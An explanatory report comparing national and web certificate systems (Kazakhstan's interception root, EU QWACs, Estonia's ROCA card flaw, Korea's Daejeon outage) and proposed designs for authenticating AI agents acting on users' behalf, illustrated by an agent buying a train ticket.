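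If a thief steals a website's private key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for an average of 199 days with a 398-day certificate, or about 24 days with a 47-day one. A site with 47-day certificates has to renew about eight times a year, which is practical only if software does it. The ballot that set the 47-day limit also cuts how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site's name, from 398 days to 10. Someone who sells a web address will then be unable to get new certificates for it soon after the sale.

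Shorter lifetimes would have done little against the DigiNotar attack. The earliest false certificates date from 10 July, so under a 47-day limit they would have expired on 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked the one for Google. Expiry works much better against a stolen website key than against a compromised CA, because an intruder who still controls the CA can issue another certificate.

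It should, however, make large CAs easier to remove. A browser maker can refuse a CA's new certificates and let the old ones run out, which would take at most 47 days under the final limit. The browser can tell new certificates from old by the timestamps in the public logs, even if the CA puts a false date in a certificate. In 2025 Google used this method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, whose compliance it no longer trusted. Chrome rejects their certificates if the logs' timestamps are later than 31 July 2025, but accepts earlier ones until they expire. This method works for a CA that has become unreliable, but even 47 days is too long to wait if an intruder is issuing false certificates.

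Frequent renewal also makes sites more dependent on their issuer. A week's outage at a CA usually won't affect a site with a year-long certificate, but a site with a six-day certificate will stop working unless it switches to another CA in time.

The logging rule and the lifetime limits apply only to CAs that browser makers have accepted. Chrome does not enforce them for a root that a user, an employer or an installer adds to a computer, because companies use such roots for their own internal systems. A criminal with the root key that Yun and colleagues found inside a Korean security program could therefore have signed long-lived certificates that appeared in no public log, and so could a government that got its citizens to install its own root.

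## What happened when other governments built or imposed certificates?

In July 2019, Kazakhstan's government tried to get citizens to install its own root certificate. In 2017, Estonia found a flaw in the identity cards of more than half its population and repaired many of them over the internet. South Korea's government also took charge of certificates, with different results. Comparing these cases helps to show whether Korea's trouble came from state involvement itself or from particular decisions.

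### Kazakhstan's root certificate

Kazakhstan changed its communications law in November 2015 to require internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on traffic to and from other countries. It dropped the plan after several organisations sued, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). The government also asked Mozilla to add its root CA to Firefox. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and the government might use the root to intercept traffic.

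On 17 July 2019 the government had providers tell their customers to install a root called Qaznet Trust Network on every device. A text message from one provider warned that people without it would have trouble reaching some sites. The interception worked roughly like this:

1. A customer opens facebook.com, and her browser sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of the connection.
2. Equipment at Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider, recognises the name and connects to the real site in her place.
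3. The equipment makes a copy of the site's certificate with a different public key, and signs it under the Qaznet root.
4. If she has installed the root, her browser accepts the copy and shows the usual padlock. The equipment can then read everything she sends and receives.

Installing the root was optional, but most of the targeted sites used a setting that stops browsers from letting users click past a certificate error. People without the root therefore could not open those sites when their traffic was intercepted.

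Sundara Raman and colleagues found that the equipment reacted to traffic in either direction, so they could test it from North America by connecting to servers in Kazakhstan and asking for google.com. Of 6,736 servers, 7% returned a false certificate in tests from North America and 24% in tests from a machine inside the country. Every affected path ran through Kazakhtelecom. The researchers then tested the domain names of the 10,000 most popular sites, and 37 triggered the interception. Twenty belonged to Google and seven to Facebook, and most of the 37 were for social media or communication. Providers had told customers that the certificate would protect them from fraud and hacking, but the choice of sites suggests that the purpose was surveillance.

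The percentages describe network routes, not people. The researchers asked some of the targeted services how many users were affected, but none could share data. The system ran intermittently for 21 days, and the government shut it down on 7 August.

Two weeks later Firefox and Chrome blocked the Qaznet root, even for users who had installed it themselves. Apple blocked it too, according to the EFF, an American digital rights group. The government called the exercise a successful pilot and said it might repeat it. In December 2020 it tried again with a new root, which browser makers also blocked. Browser makers can block only the roots they know about, so the government can always make another. *Kazakhstan*, a later report by OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, again describes interception.

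Browser makers were able to protect Kazakhs from their own government because no law that bound the companies required them to accept its root certificate. European Union legislators were soon considering a law that critics thought would impose such a requirement.

### The EU's website certificates

The EU created qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs) in 2014 as part of eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identity and signatures. A QWAC names the person or company behind a website and comes from an issuer that a national supervisor has approved and put on a public list. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer et al., 2025) reports that few sites outside finance adopted them. Browsers used to display company names from a similar commercial certificate, but all the major ones had stopped by 2020, after studies suggested that the display did little for users, a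 finding some people dispute.

In June 2021 the European Commission proposed that browsers should have to recognise QWACs and show the website owner's name. Mozilla objected that this would disrupt its vetting, in which anyone can comment publicly on a CA that applies to join its root store. The dispute grew in 2023, when a leaked draft seemed to widen the browsers' duties and weaken the safeguards. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against it. The Internet Society's *Mandated Qualified Web Authentication Certificates (QWACs)* (2023) warned of "bad" government-mandated roots and argued that procedures "after the fact" could not undo the damage. It called for the law to separate proof of who owns a website from the certificate that secures the connection.

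The critics feared that any member state could approve a CA able to certify any website, and that browsers would have to keep trusting it. Supporters called such arguments disinformation. They pointed out that approved issuers are publicly supervised and legally liable, and saw QWACs as a way to depend less on large foreign technology companies. They had a point about accountability, since nobody elects browser makers. But supervision alone is not enough, because DigiNotar was supervised and had passed its audits.

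The regulation that the European Union adopted in April 2024 still requires browsers to recognise QWACs and display the site owner's name. It also forbids any mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond its own. Its preamble, however, leaves browser makers free to choose how they authenticate site names and encrypt traffic. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission said that browsers have to support QWACs solely to display the owner's identity. This distinction between displaying identity and securing the connection answers the main objection, although it appears in the preamble and the statement, not in the article that imposes the duty.

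The regulation limits browser makers more clearly when something goes wrong. They may act against a particular certificate or set of certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a breach. They must then explain their action in writing to the Commission, the supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's owner. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end its measures. If this rule had covered DigiNotar's website certificates in 2011, Mozilla could still have blocked them at once, but the Dutch supervisor could later have asked Mozilla to lift the block.

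The harm a corrupt issuer could do depends on the technical design, and a European standard published in 2025 allows two. In the first, a site uses one certificate both to secure the connection and to prove its owner's identity, and the issuer must be in the browser's root store as well as on the EU's list. In the second, the site secures the connection with an ordinary certificate and links it to a separate qualified certificate that identifies the owner. The browser checks the ordinary certificate against its own root store and uses the EU's list only to verify the owner's name. A corrupt issuer that has only a government's approval could therefore attach a false company name to a site under the second design but not the first. Neither design would let it intercept connections to other sites as Kazakhstan did.

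Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, asked the European Commission to state that certificate issuers need not belong to a browser's root programme, arguing that browser makers are not allowed to add their own conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts the standard for use in browsers but does not include that statement. Browser makers therefore seem to have kept control over which issuers can secure a connection.

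These technical rules apply from 6 January 2027. Firefox supports QWACs from version 153, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). The change does not affect Firefox for Android, according to keeler, the engineer who made it (*enable QWACs by default on desktop*). Dikshit and colleagues compared 20 arguments from both sides and interviewed 15 experts. They conclude that many of the predicted harms and benefits still depend on how people implement the law. They knew of no official guidance on how browsers should display the site owner's name. They note that checks on the owner vary in strictness, and the weakest may be looser than those for some ordinary commercial certificates. A displayed name could then reassure people more than it should.

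### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia's government goes much further with certificates than the EU's regulation does. It issues a national identity card whose chip holds private keys, and Estonians use the card to sign documents, log in to services and vote online. Like the hardware tokens that few Korean bank customers used, the chip is designed never to release its keys. An Estonian's computer therefore has no equivalent of the NPKI folder that malware could copy from a Korean customer's computer.

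Estonians must have a card, but online they can instead use Mobile-ID, which keeps the key on a phone's SIM card, or a newer app called Smart-ID. According to the University of Tartu, all three have the same legal status.

On 30 August 2017 researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in the cards' chips, now known as ROCA. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, had found it in software from Infineon, a German chipmaker. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, as 33 is the product of 3 and 11. A chip should choose these primes almost entirely at random. Infineon's software instead built each prime, p, from a formula, probably to save time:

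p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a known number, the product of at least the first several dozen primes, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a are secret. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but k has only about 37 bits and a about 62. The chip therefore chose each prime from roughly 2^99 possibilities instead of 2^256.

That is still far too many to try. But the mathematician Don Coppersmith had shown in the 1990s how to calculate the rest of a prime from about half of its bits. For each guess at a, the formula gives part of the prime, and Coppersmith's method either finds the rest or shows that the guess was wrong. M provided more information than the method needed, so Nemec and colleagues replaced it with a smaller number that divides it. This left just enough information for the method to work and far fewer values of a to try.

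Researchers calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the length used on Estonia's cards, would take one processor core at most 100 years, and 50 on average. The work is easy to divide, so a thousand cores would need about 18 days on average. An attacker needed only the public key, not the card or its PIN. A test taking microseconds showed whether a public key came from the faulty software.

Nemec and colleagues estimate that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Products containing the software had passed two widely recognised security certifications. Infineon supplied the software only in compiled form, even for certification, which made such a flaw harder to spot. Putting keys in hardware had protected Estonians from ordinary malware, but made them depend on code that few people could inspect.

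### Suspension and repair

RIA made the problem public within a week. It said in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) that it had no evidence of misuse and that the cards remained valid. ERR News (2017) reported that cards issued before mid-October 2014 had a different chip and were safe, and that Mobile-ID, which the government urged people to get, was also safe.

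The state suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards in early November, about two months after it learned of the flaw. By then, cardholders could download new software and update their cards from their own computers. The chip then made new keys with a method based on elliptic curves, which did not use Infineon's faulty formula. People had until the end of March 2018 to update. According to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), they updated about 330,000 of the roughly 800,000 affected cards in the first month after the suspension.

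Waiting two months was risky because anyone who broke a key in September or October could have signed documents in its owner's name. Suspending the cards immediately would have protected people from this, but hundreds of thousands would have lost a way to use online services before a repair existed. The decision turned out well in that no theft is known to have resulted, though a signature forged with a broken key would look exactly like a real one.

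Estonia was also lucky that its chips supported a second method. Otherwise, the state would have had to replace the cards physically, which takes much longer. Recommendations quoted by Schneier (2017), in *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw*, therefore include planning to replace algorithms, expanding the capacity to update cards, depending less on a single identity platform and using alternatives more. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, RIA advises other governments on supply chains and continuity plans, and suggests that they combine their influence when they buy and certify technology.

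Combined influence might have helped Estonia get an earlier warning. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president, said that Infineon discovered the flaw in February 2017 but that neither it nor Gemalto, which made the cards, told Estonia. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* also reports that Spain deactivated the certificates on identity cards made since April 2015. A Spanish newspaper estimated that more than 17 million cards could be affected. The two countries had separate certificate authorities but faced the same emergency because their cards contained the same supplier's code.

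The cards had another problem besides ROCA. Arnis Paršovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, noticed two cards with matching public keys, which should never happen if each chip makes its own. Postimees, an Estonian newspaper, reports that Gemalto had set up the state's machines to generate some keys outside the chips, against the security policy. Someone could have copied those keys before they reached the cards, although nobody has reported a theft. Officials took nearly 18 months to confirm the finding. Paršovs believes that similar incidents recur because Estonia does not investigate them thoroughly enough.

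He also found that criminals use phishing to steal money every month from dozens of users of Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, the alternatives that had been so useful in 2017. He considers the card much more secure in several respects. If a bank accepts several methods equally, a thief can attack whichever is easiest. A bank can reduce this risk by accepting the weaker methods only for small payments.

### The fire in Daejeon

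A state identity system can also fail without an attack. On the evening of 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs many of the South Korean government's systems. The government first counted 647 systems out of service and later corrected the figure to 709.

The fire stopped the mobile ID, a phone version of official identity documents, and the service that banks use to check whether a resident registration card is genuine. Airports asked passengers to bring a physical card, and banks could accept other documents, such as driving licences, that they checked through different systems. Existing mobile IDs worked again within about three days, but the government took longer to resume issuing new ones. It restored the last of the 709 systems only at the end of December.

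The fire did not damage the credentials on people's phones, but using them depended on central systems. A relying party that already has the issuer's public key can check a signature and an expiry date while the issuer is offline, but it may accept a credential that the issuer has just revoked. At an airport gate, accepting a few revoked credentials during an outage may be better than turning everyone away, while a bank opening an account might reasonably wait. The EU's 2024 regulation also created an identity wallet, a phone app for identity documents, which has to work offline for some face-to-face checks.

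### Four differences between the systems

| System | Who holds the private key? | Are other methods legal? | Who can withdraw trust? | How fast can someone replace a flawed part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's accredited certificate | the customer, usually in a file that malware can copy | rarely for online banking from 2007 to 2015 | the state | slowly, because each bank distributed its own software |
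| Estonia's identity card | the citizen, in a chip | yes | the state | a remote repair took about two months to prepare and several more to reach people |
| Kazakhstan's root | the government held the key that signed the false certificates | yes, but people without the root could not open some sites | browser makers | browser makers blocked it in five weeks, but the government could make a new one |
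| EU website certificates | the website, while approved issuers hold the signing keys | yes | browser makers for the connection, supervisors for qualified status | not yet tested |
| Korea's mobile ID | the citizen, on a phone | yes, including a physical card | the state | existing IDs returned in about three days |

State involvement alone does not explain Korea's trouble. Estonia's state also chose the technology, required people to hold the card and decided when to suspend it. Estonians also had to install software, but the state offered one package for Windows, macOS and Linux, so the card did not tie them to a single browser. This supports Park's view that Korea's browser lock-in came from how officials and companies carried out the law. The comparison is limited because Estonia has only 1.3 million people and could coordinate a repair more easily than a country of 50 million.

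Whether other methods were legal probably mattered most in an emergency. Estonia could suspend 760,000 cards partly because people could switch to Mobile-ID, and Korean banks could turn to driving licences after the fire. EU law makes using its wallet voluntary and requires that people who decline it can still reach public and private services by existing means. If a flaw like ROCA had affected every accredited certificate in 2008, Korean authorities would have had to choose between leaving customers exposed and stopping most online banking.

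It is harder to say who should be able to withdraw trust. Estonia's government had to judge its own product, and had reasons to keep the cards working. Browser makers were a useful check on Kazakhstan's government, but they are not accountable to voters and can place a heavy burden on websites. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome will start showing warnings in March 2027 on sites that rely on certain CA keys of a type called ECDSA P-256. The owners of those sites have about three months to get certificates that don't depend on those keys. They can meet that deadline only if another issuer, or another key at the same issuer, is ready.

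## How would the proposed credentials for AI agents work?

Engineers have proposed four main kinds of credential for AI agents: certificates, delegated tokens, signed web requests with payment mandates, and decentralised identifiers. All four use public-key signatures, like the Korean and web certificates. They differ in who signs, what the signature covers and whom a stranger has to trust.

Suppose Ana asks an AI agent to buy her a train ticket from Lyon to Turin for no more than 100 euros. The agent finds one for 84 euros at rail.example, a shop that neither of them has used before.

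Today the agent could open the shop's website in a browser, type in Ana's name and card number, and press the button. The shop would probably mistake the agent for Ana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) calls this impersonation and says explicit delegation should replace it. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The 100-euro limit would also be only an instruction to a language model. If the model misread it, only the limit on Ana's card would prevent a 300-euro purchase. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) favors having booking services store the card securely and enforce the spending limit themselves.

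The shop could sell the ticket without any of this, as long as it gets paid. But if Ana later disputes the charge, the shop may have to refund her. A useful credential would show who is responsible for the agent, that Ana allowed this purchase, and that she has not withdrawn her permission.

### Linking the agent to someone accountable

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the shop cannot sue it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that it should be possible to link an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. Someone first checks the person's identity and then ties it to the agent or to what the agent does. The link could help show in court that the agent made a contract on Ana's behalf. It could also make shops more willing to deal with agents, because the shops would know who to go to if something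 went wrong.

The shop would not necessarily learn Ana's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it, tell the shop only that a real person is responsible, and release the name if a legal claim required it. Internet providers already do something similar when criminal investigators ask about their users.

The link also has to identify the particular copy of the agent that bought the ticket. Many people may use the same model at once, and one session may go wrong while the others work properly. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with a model. Existing credentials are too coarse for this. An API key usually identifies a user or a device, and only at one service. If Ana's agent created a second agent to compare fares, linked identifiers would let an investigator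 trace the second back to the first.

Before relying on an identifier, the shop has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that it comes from its claimed author, and that it belongs to this instance. The shop also has to trust the author. A signature shows who wrote the identifier and whether anyone changed it. The agent can show that the identifier is its own by proving that it holds the matching private key, as a bank's website does with its certificate.

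Such links reduce anonymity, which Chan and colleagues warn could hinder whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. Attackers could also use identifiers to find valuable targets. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people. They wanted services to keep admitting agents without identifiers, although a payment service might limit how often such agents could use it. This seems sensible, because a shop paid its 84 euros up front has much less need to know who is responsible than a bank about to lend money.

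### Certificates for agents

The most direct approach is to give the agent a certificate in the web's X.509 format, with extra fields. Raza Sharif of the British company CyberSecAI proposed two such certificates in 2026. Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted either as a standard, and drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them.

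The more recent draft, from 31 July, is *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026). Its main fields might look like this for Ana's agent:

| Field | Possible value |
|---|---|
| Owner | the company that runs the agent |
| Capabilities | "pay" |
| Trust level | 3, on a scale from 0 to 4, which is the minimum for payments |
| Delegation limit | 0, so the agent may not pass the job to another agent |
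| Kill-switch address | where an authorised person can order the platform to stop the agent |
| Validity | 1 to 24 hours for an agent with a single task |

The certificate has no field for the 100-euro limit. The owner field is for an organisation, so Ana's name may not appear anywhere. The profile seems better suited to a company's purchasing agent. In Sharif's example, CrossCert, one of South Korea's former accredited authorities, issues a one-year certificate to a Samsung agent called "procurement-bot".

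*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), the earlier draft, comes closer to what Ana needs. The version published in April expired on 10 October. It includes an optional field for the human principal and lets the issuer set a maximum for each transaction, or for all transactions in a given period. Ana's limit would appear as 10,000 cents. A purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent creates a pair of keys and requests a certificate from the CA of the company that runs it.
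2. The CA checks its evidence about the agent, records the certificate in a public log and signs it. The certificate lasts an hour by default.
3. The agent sends the certificate to rail.example and proves that it holds the private key.
4. The shop checks the CA's signature, the dates, whether the CA has revoked the certificate, and whether 84 euros is within the limit.

Ana doesn't sign anything when she gives the agent its job. If she later denies asking for a ticket, the shop's only evidence that she did is the word of the company that runs her agent. A Korean customer's signature on a transfer at least came from her own key.

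The CA also vouches for less than the shop might assume. The July draft requires it to check that the organisation controls the internet domain in the certificate, but not that the listed capabilities are correct. A certificate that lists "pay" may therefore show only that the company running the agent asked for that permission.

The extra fields restrict the agent only if the shop's software enforces them. The July draft requires issuers to mark these fields as non-critical, so software that doesn't recognise them will accept the certificate anyway. Existing systems can therefore handle the certificates, but might ignore every limit in them. Sharif's April draft has shops refuse access if they cannot read the list of capabilities, which is safer but requires every shop to update its software first.

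The trust ratings look like the weakest part of both drafts. In the April version, the CA gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, which rises when shops report successful transactions and falls over time, typically by two points an hour. Financial operations require a score of at least 80, so an agent that starts at exactly 80 would drop below the threshold almost at once without doing anything wrong. A good score may also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

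Establishing trust between organisations that have never dealt with each other is harder. In the April design, organisations exchange lists of the CAs they use through channels arranged in advance, and a shop must reject agents from any organisation whose list it doesn't have. rail.example has never dealt with the company behind Ana's agent, so it would reject the agent. To avoid this, shops would need something like a browser's root store for agents.

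A certificate can expire within the hour, or the CA can revoke it and publish the change within 60 seconds. Revoking an agent's certificate also revokes those of any agents it has delegated to. The July draft adds the kill switch, which stops the agent itself. If the platform cannot reach the kill-switch address, it has to treat the agent as revoked, so an outage at that address would stop legitimate agents too. Sharif also recommends that shops check for revocation online at every interaction, although such checks have worked badly on the web.

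Companies have begun issuing certificates to agents without waiting for a standard. Sharif cites a March 2026 survey by the security company HID in which 16% of enterprises said they already issued them. The figure doesn't show how many outside shops would accept those certificates.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Many people already use delegated tokens without knowing it. When someone lets a calendar app read her bookings from an airline's website, the two services usually use a protocol called OAuth. She logs in to the airline and approves the access, and the app receives a token, a piece of data that gives it limited access without her password. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an ID token, in which an identity provider such as Google confirms who has logged in.

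South and colleagues would add two more tokens for agents. Ana's purchase would then work like this:

1. Ana logs in to her identity provider, which signs an ID token for her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token describes the agent, perhaps including its maker and its known limitations.
3. Ana signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It could allow one train ticket for up to 100 euros, bought before midnight.
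4. The agent presents the tokens to rail.example. The shop checks the signatures and the expiry time, makes sure that the tokens belong together, and compares the price with the limit.

This gives the shop better evidence than the certificate drafts do, because Ana signs the grant herself. But she needs a private key to sign it, and someone has to store that key more safely than Korean bank customers stored theirs.

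A simpler version puts both identities into one token, which the identity provider signs. South describes a format in which one field names the user who gave the authority and another names the agent using it. A sample token in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) is for an agent that manages a user's email. It is valid for 24 hours and lists permission to read mail, write drafts and view a calendar, but not to send anything.

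Someone has to turn Ana's request into rules that a computer can enforce, and settle details such as whether the 100 euros includes the booking fee. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate her words into a precise rule, which she then approves. Ordinary software enforces the rule, so it still holds if the agent misunderstands her or a malicious page misleads the agent. This depends on Ana checking what she approves, but people who get too many requests for approval tend to click "allow" without reading. South would therefore let routine actions through automatically and message the user only when an agent tries something unusual.

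Delegation becomes more complicated if Ana's agent hires another agent to find the fare. The first agent could ask the identity provider for a second token with a lower limit, which is easy to control but takes time. Some newer tokens let the first agent add restrictions without contacting the provider. The shop would still lack a standard way to check the whole chain, the gap that Otsuka and colleagues identified.

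Withdrawing a token can be difficult for the same reason. Ana can tell her identity provider to cancel the agent's access, and the provider can pass this on to services that support a common system for security alerts. But a shop that checks tokens offline will not receive the alert, and neither will a second agent that already holds a restricted copy. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. This works well for a single train ticket, provided that someone keeps count, because a token that permits one purchase cannot be used again even if nobody revokes it.

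The shop still has to trust the identity provider. A large provider that many shops already accept would make this easy, but it could learn where Ana shops whenever a shop asked it to check a token. South finds that existing OAuth systems work well inside one company but less well between organisations. For an agent's first contact with a shop, a proposal called KYAPay combines verified identity and payment details in one token, so the agent could open an account and pay in a single step.

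Tokens are well ahead in deployment. The Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting language models to outside tools, originally had no authentication but now uses OAuth. South reported in October 2025 that Microsoft, Okta and others were also rolling out products to manage companies' agents, and that these products had limited compatibility with one another. Most of these systems cover an agent's access to accounts and tools that its user or employer already has. The formats that would let an unfamiliar site such as rail.example verify Ana's grant are still proposals.

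### Signed requests and payment mandates

Many websites block automated visitors, so rail.example might turn Ana's agent away before it could show any credential. Web Bot Auth is meant to help websites distinguish responsible operators of automated programs from others. The company that runs the agent signs the agent's requests, and each request points to a web address where the company publishes its public keys. The website fetches the right key, checks the signature and decides whether to let the agent in.

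*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the details. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and published its first version on 1 September 2026. This puts it further along than Sharif's certificates, but it is not yet a standard. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a public card on which an operator can state who it is, what its agents are for and how often it expects them to send requests.

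The shop learns from the signature which company runs the agent, but not who Ana is or whether she wanted a ticket. This is good for her privacy, and knowing the company may be enough for the shop to let the agent look at fares. If the company stops using a key, it can remove the key from its published list, but a shop with a saved copy of the list might accept the key for a while longer. A shop can also block a company whose agents misbehave.

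Visa applies the same kind of signature to shopping in its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it announced with Cloudflare in October 2025. Visa vets the agents, and a shop can check that a request comes from an approved one. The shop relies on Visa's judgement, so it does not have to assess every agent company itself.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol deals with the question that signed requests leave open, which is whether the user agreed to the purchase. It uses signed records called mandates. In South's description, Ana's purchase would have two stages:

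1. Ana's instruction becomes an Intent Mandate, which she signs. It might permit a train ticket from Lyon to Turin for up to 100 euros.
2. When the agent finds the 84-euro ticket, a Cart Mandate records that particular purchase. Ana can approve and sign it herself. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate for her, but only if the purchase meets her conditions exactly.

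If the shop added 20 euros of travel insurance at the last step, the total would be 104 euros and the agent would have to go back to Ana. If she later disputed a valid purchase, the shop could produce both records.

Signing the cart protects Ana more than signing only the intent. Her signature on the cart covers the shop and the price, as a Korean customer's signature covered the payee and the amount. If she signs only the intent, the agent can shop while she is away, but her signature does not cover the choice of shop. Most people would probably accept this for a small purchase like a train ticket, but not for a house.

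If the shop, rail.example, sees in the Intent Mandate that Ana will pay up to 100 euros, it has a reason to charge her more than 84. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) raises a similar concern, that a service which knows too much about a user's plans may bias the transaction. The same problem arises with any certificate or token that shows the spending limit to the seller. It would be better for Ana's bank or payment company to check the limit and tell the shop only that the payment is approved.

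The payment company is also better placed to enforce a total. Suppose the agent sends orders to two shops at once. Each shop sees a valid limit of 100 euros, and Ana ends up with two tickets. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. Before each payment, the system sets aside the money from the user's budget, then issues a credential that works once, for that exact payment, and fails if anyone changes the payee or the amount. The system would refuse the second order because the budget was already committed. Blackburn, Hines and their colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

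Signed requests can also carry the other kinds of credentials. In February 2026, Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's working group on web protocols whether to adopt a draft that lets the signer use an anonymous key, a link to published keys, a certificate or a delegated token. An agent could then browse fares anonymously and identify itself only when ready to buy.

By October 2025, Web Bot Auth had support from Cloudflare, Vercel (a web-hosting company) and Browserbase (which runs browsers for agents). Shops that already use Cloudflare may find signed requests the easiest of these designs to adopt, because Cloudflare can check the signatures for them.

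### Identifiers without a central issuer

In the fourth approach, agents get identifiers that do not depend on a single provider. The owner of a decentralised identifier (DID) creates it and publishes a document for it that contains the public keys. The document may be on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain) or in an ordinary online directory. The owner can replace a lost or stolen key by updating the document, without asking a certificate authority.

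Like a FIDO key, a DID by itself shows only that the same party has come back. To learn more, the shop needs a verifiable credential, a signed statement in which an issuer vouches for some fact. A railway could issue one that confirms Ana's right to a discount. Some types of credential could let Ana prove she is under 26 without revealing her date of birth.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. The person or company in charge of an agent creates two pairs of keys, one for managing the identity and one for everyday signatures, and registers the DID on a blockchain. Issuers then test the agent and sign credentials about it. For example, to confirm which language model the agent uses, an issuer can ask it to write something and check the text for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the model's maker has built into its output.

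When Ana's agent contacts the agent acting for the shop rail.example, the shop's agent sends it a random number. Ana's agent signs the number together with its credentials. The shop's agent looks up the DID, checks the signatures and expiry dates, and confirms that the credentials belong to Ana's agent and come from issuers on its list. It can then give Ana's agent a small task to see whether it is working properly, and compare fingerprints of the conversation so far in case one side has lost part of it.

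Xu and colleagues exaggerate when they call the system "trustless", because they assume that the issuers and whoever set up the agent behave correctly. A blockchain can replace the organisation that keeps the register of keys, but the shop still needs a list of issuers it trusts. Their checks cover expiry dates but not whether an issuer has revoked a credential. The credentials also mostly describe what the agent is and what it can do, so Ana would need to supply another one that permits the purchase.

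KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, includes credentials for this kind of delegation. The identity company Vouched donated the design in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops open standards. According to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), a shop could verify the agent, the human buyer and the buyer's permission without any earlier arrangement between the parties. The shop can check the signatures this way, but it still has to decide whether to trust whoever confirmed that the buyer is Ana.

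The design has three levels. The first uses existing login tokens so that companies can start quickly. The second adds full DIDs, delegation credentials and revocation. The third adds permanent audit records and tools for managing agents over time. A shop would need to know which level it was dealing with, because the first doesn't support revocation.

Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs show how several agents could share a job. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris and signs a token with that limit. The coordinator gives a flight agent its own token for $1,500. At first the agents may only reserve seats and rooms. Once the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator cancels those tokens and issues new ones that allow the agents to spend specific amounts. Each agent keeps its keys in a separate wallet program that the language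 model cannot read, so a malicious message can't trick the model into revealing them.

Ana can invalidate the whole chain of tokens by cancelling the first one, because a booking service that follows the chain back will find that the original permission has gone. This works only if the service checks online. Subramanian and Sengupta accept the delay this adds, which is reasonable for a holiday booking. They also note that services such as banks would have to register Ana's public key in advance to recognise her tokens. Her bank could do that, but rail.example has no record of her.

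Most of these designs are still prototypes. Xu and colleagues ran theirs on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. That cost is small for an agent that works for months but noticeable for one that exists only to buy a ticket. The KYA-OS developers had shown early demonstrations of purchases by April 2026.

### The four designs compared

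For Ana's ticket, a combination looks more practical than any single design. The shop could admit the agent based on a signed request, and her payment company could check a mandate that states her limit. The shop would then have to trust only a payment company that it probably already uses. With certificates or DIDs, the shop has the harder task of choosing which unfamiliar issuers to trust.

| | Certificates | Delegated tokens | Signed requests and payment mandates | Decentralised identifiers |
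|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues or signs? | a CA, often that of the company running the agent | an identity provider, and in some designs the user | the agent's operator signs requests; the user signs mandates | the owner creates the identifier; issuers sign credentials about the agent |
| Lifetime | an hour by default in one draft, up to a year in the other | often hours, or a single use | a request or a purchase | long for the identifier, limited for credentials |
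| Privacy | the shop sees the owner, and public logs may list the agent | the identity provider may learn where the user shops | the shop need not learn the user's name from a signed request; the payment company sees the purchase | the user can reveal selected facts, but shops can track an identifier that she reuses |
| Revocation | expiry, revocation by the CA, or a kill switch | the provider cancels access, but offline checks miss it | the operator removes its key; the payment company can refuse a payment | the owner can change keys; support for revoking credentials varies |
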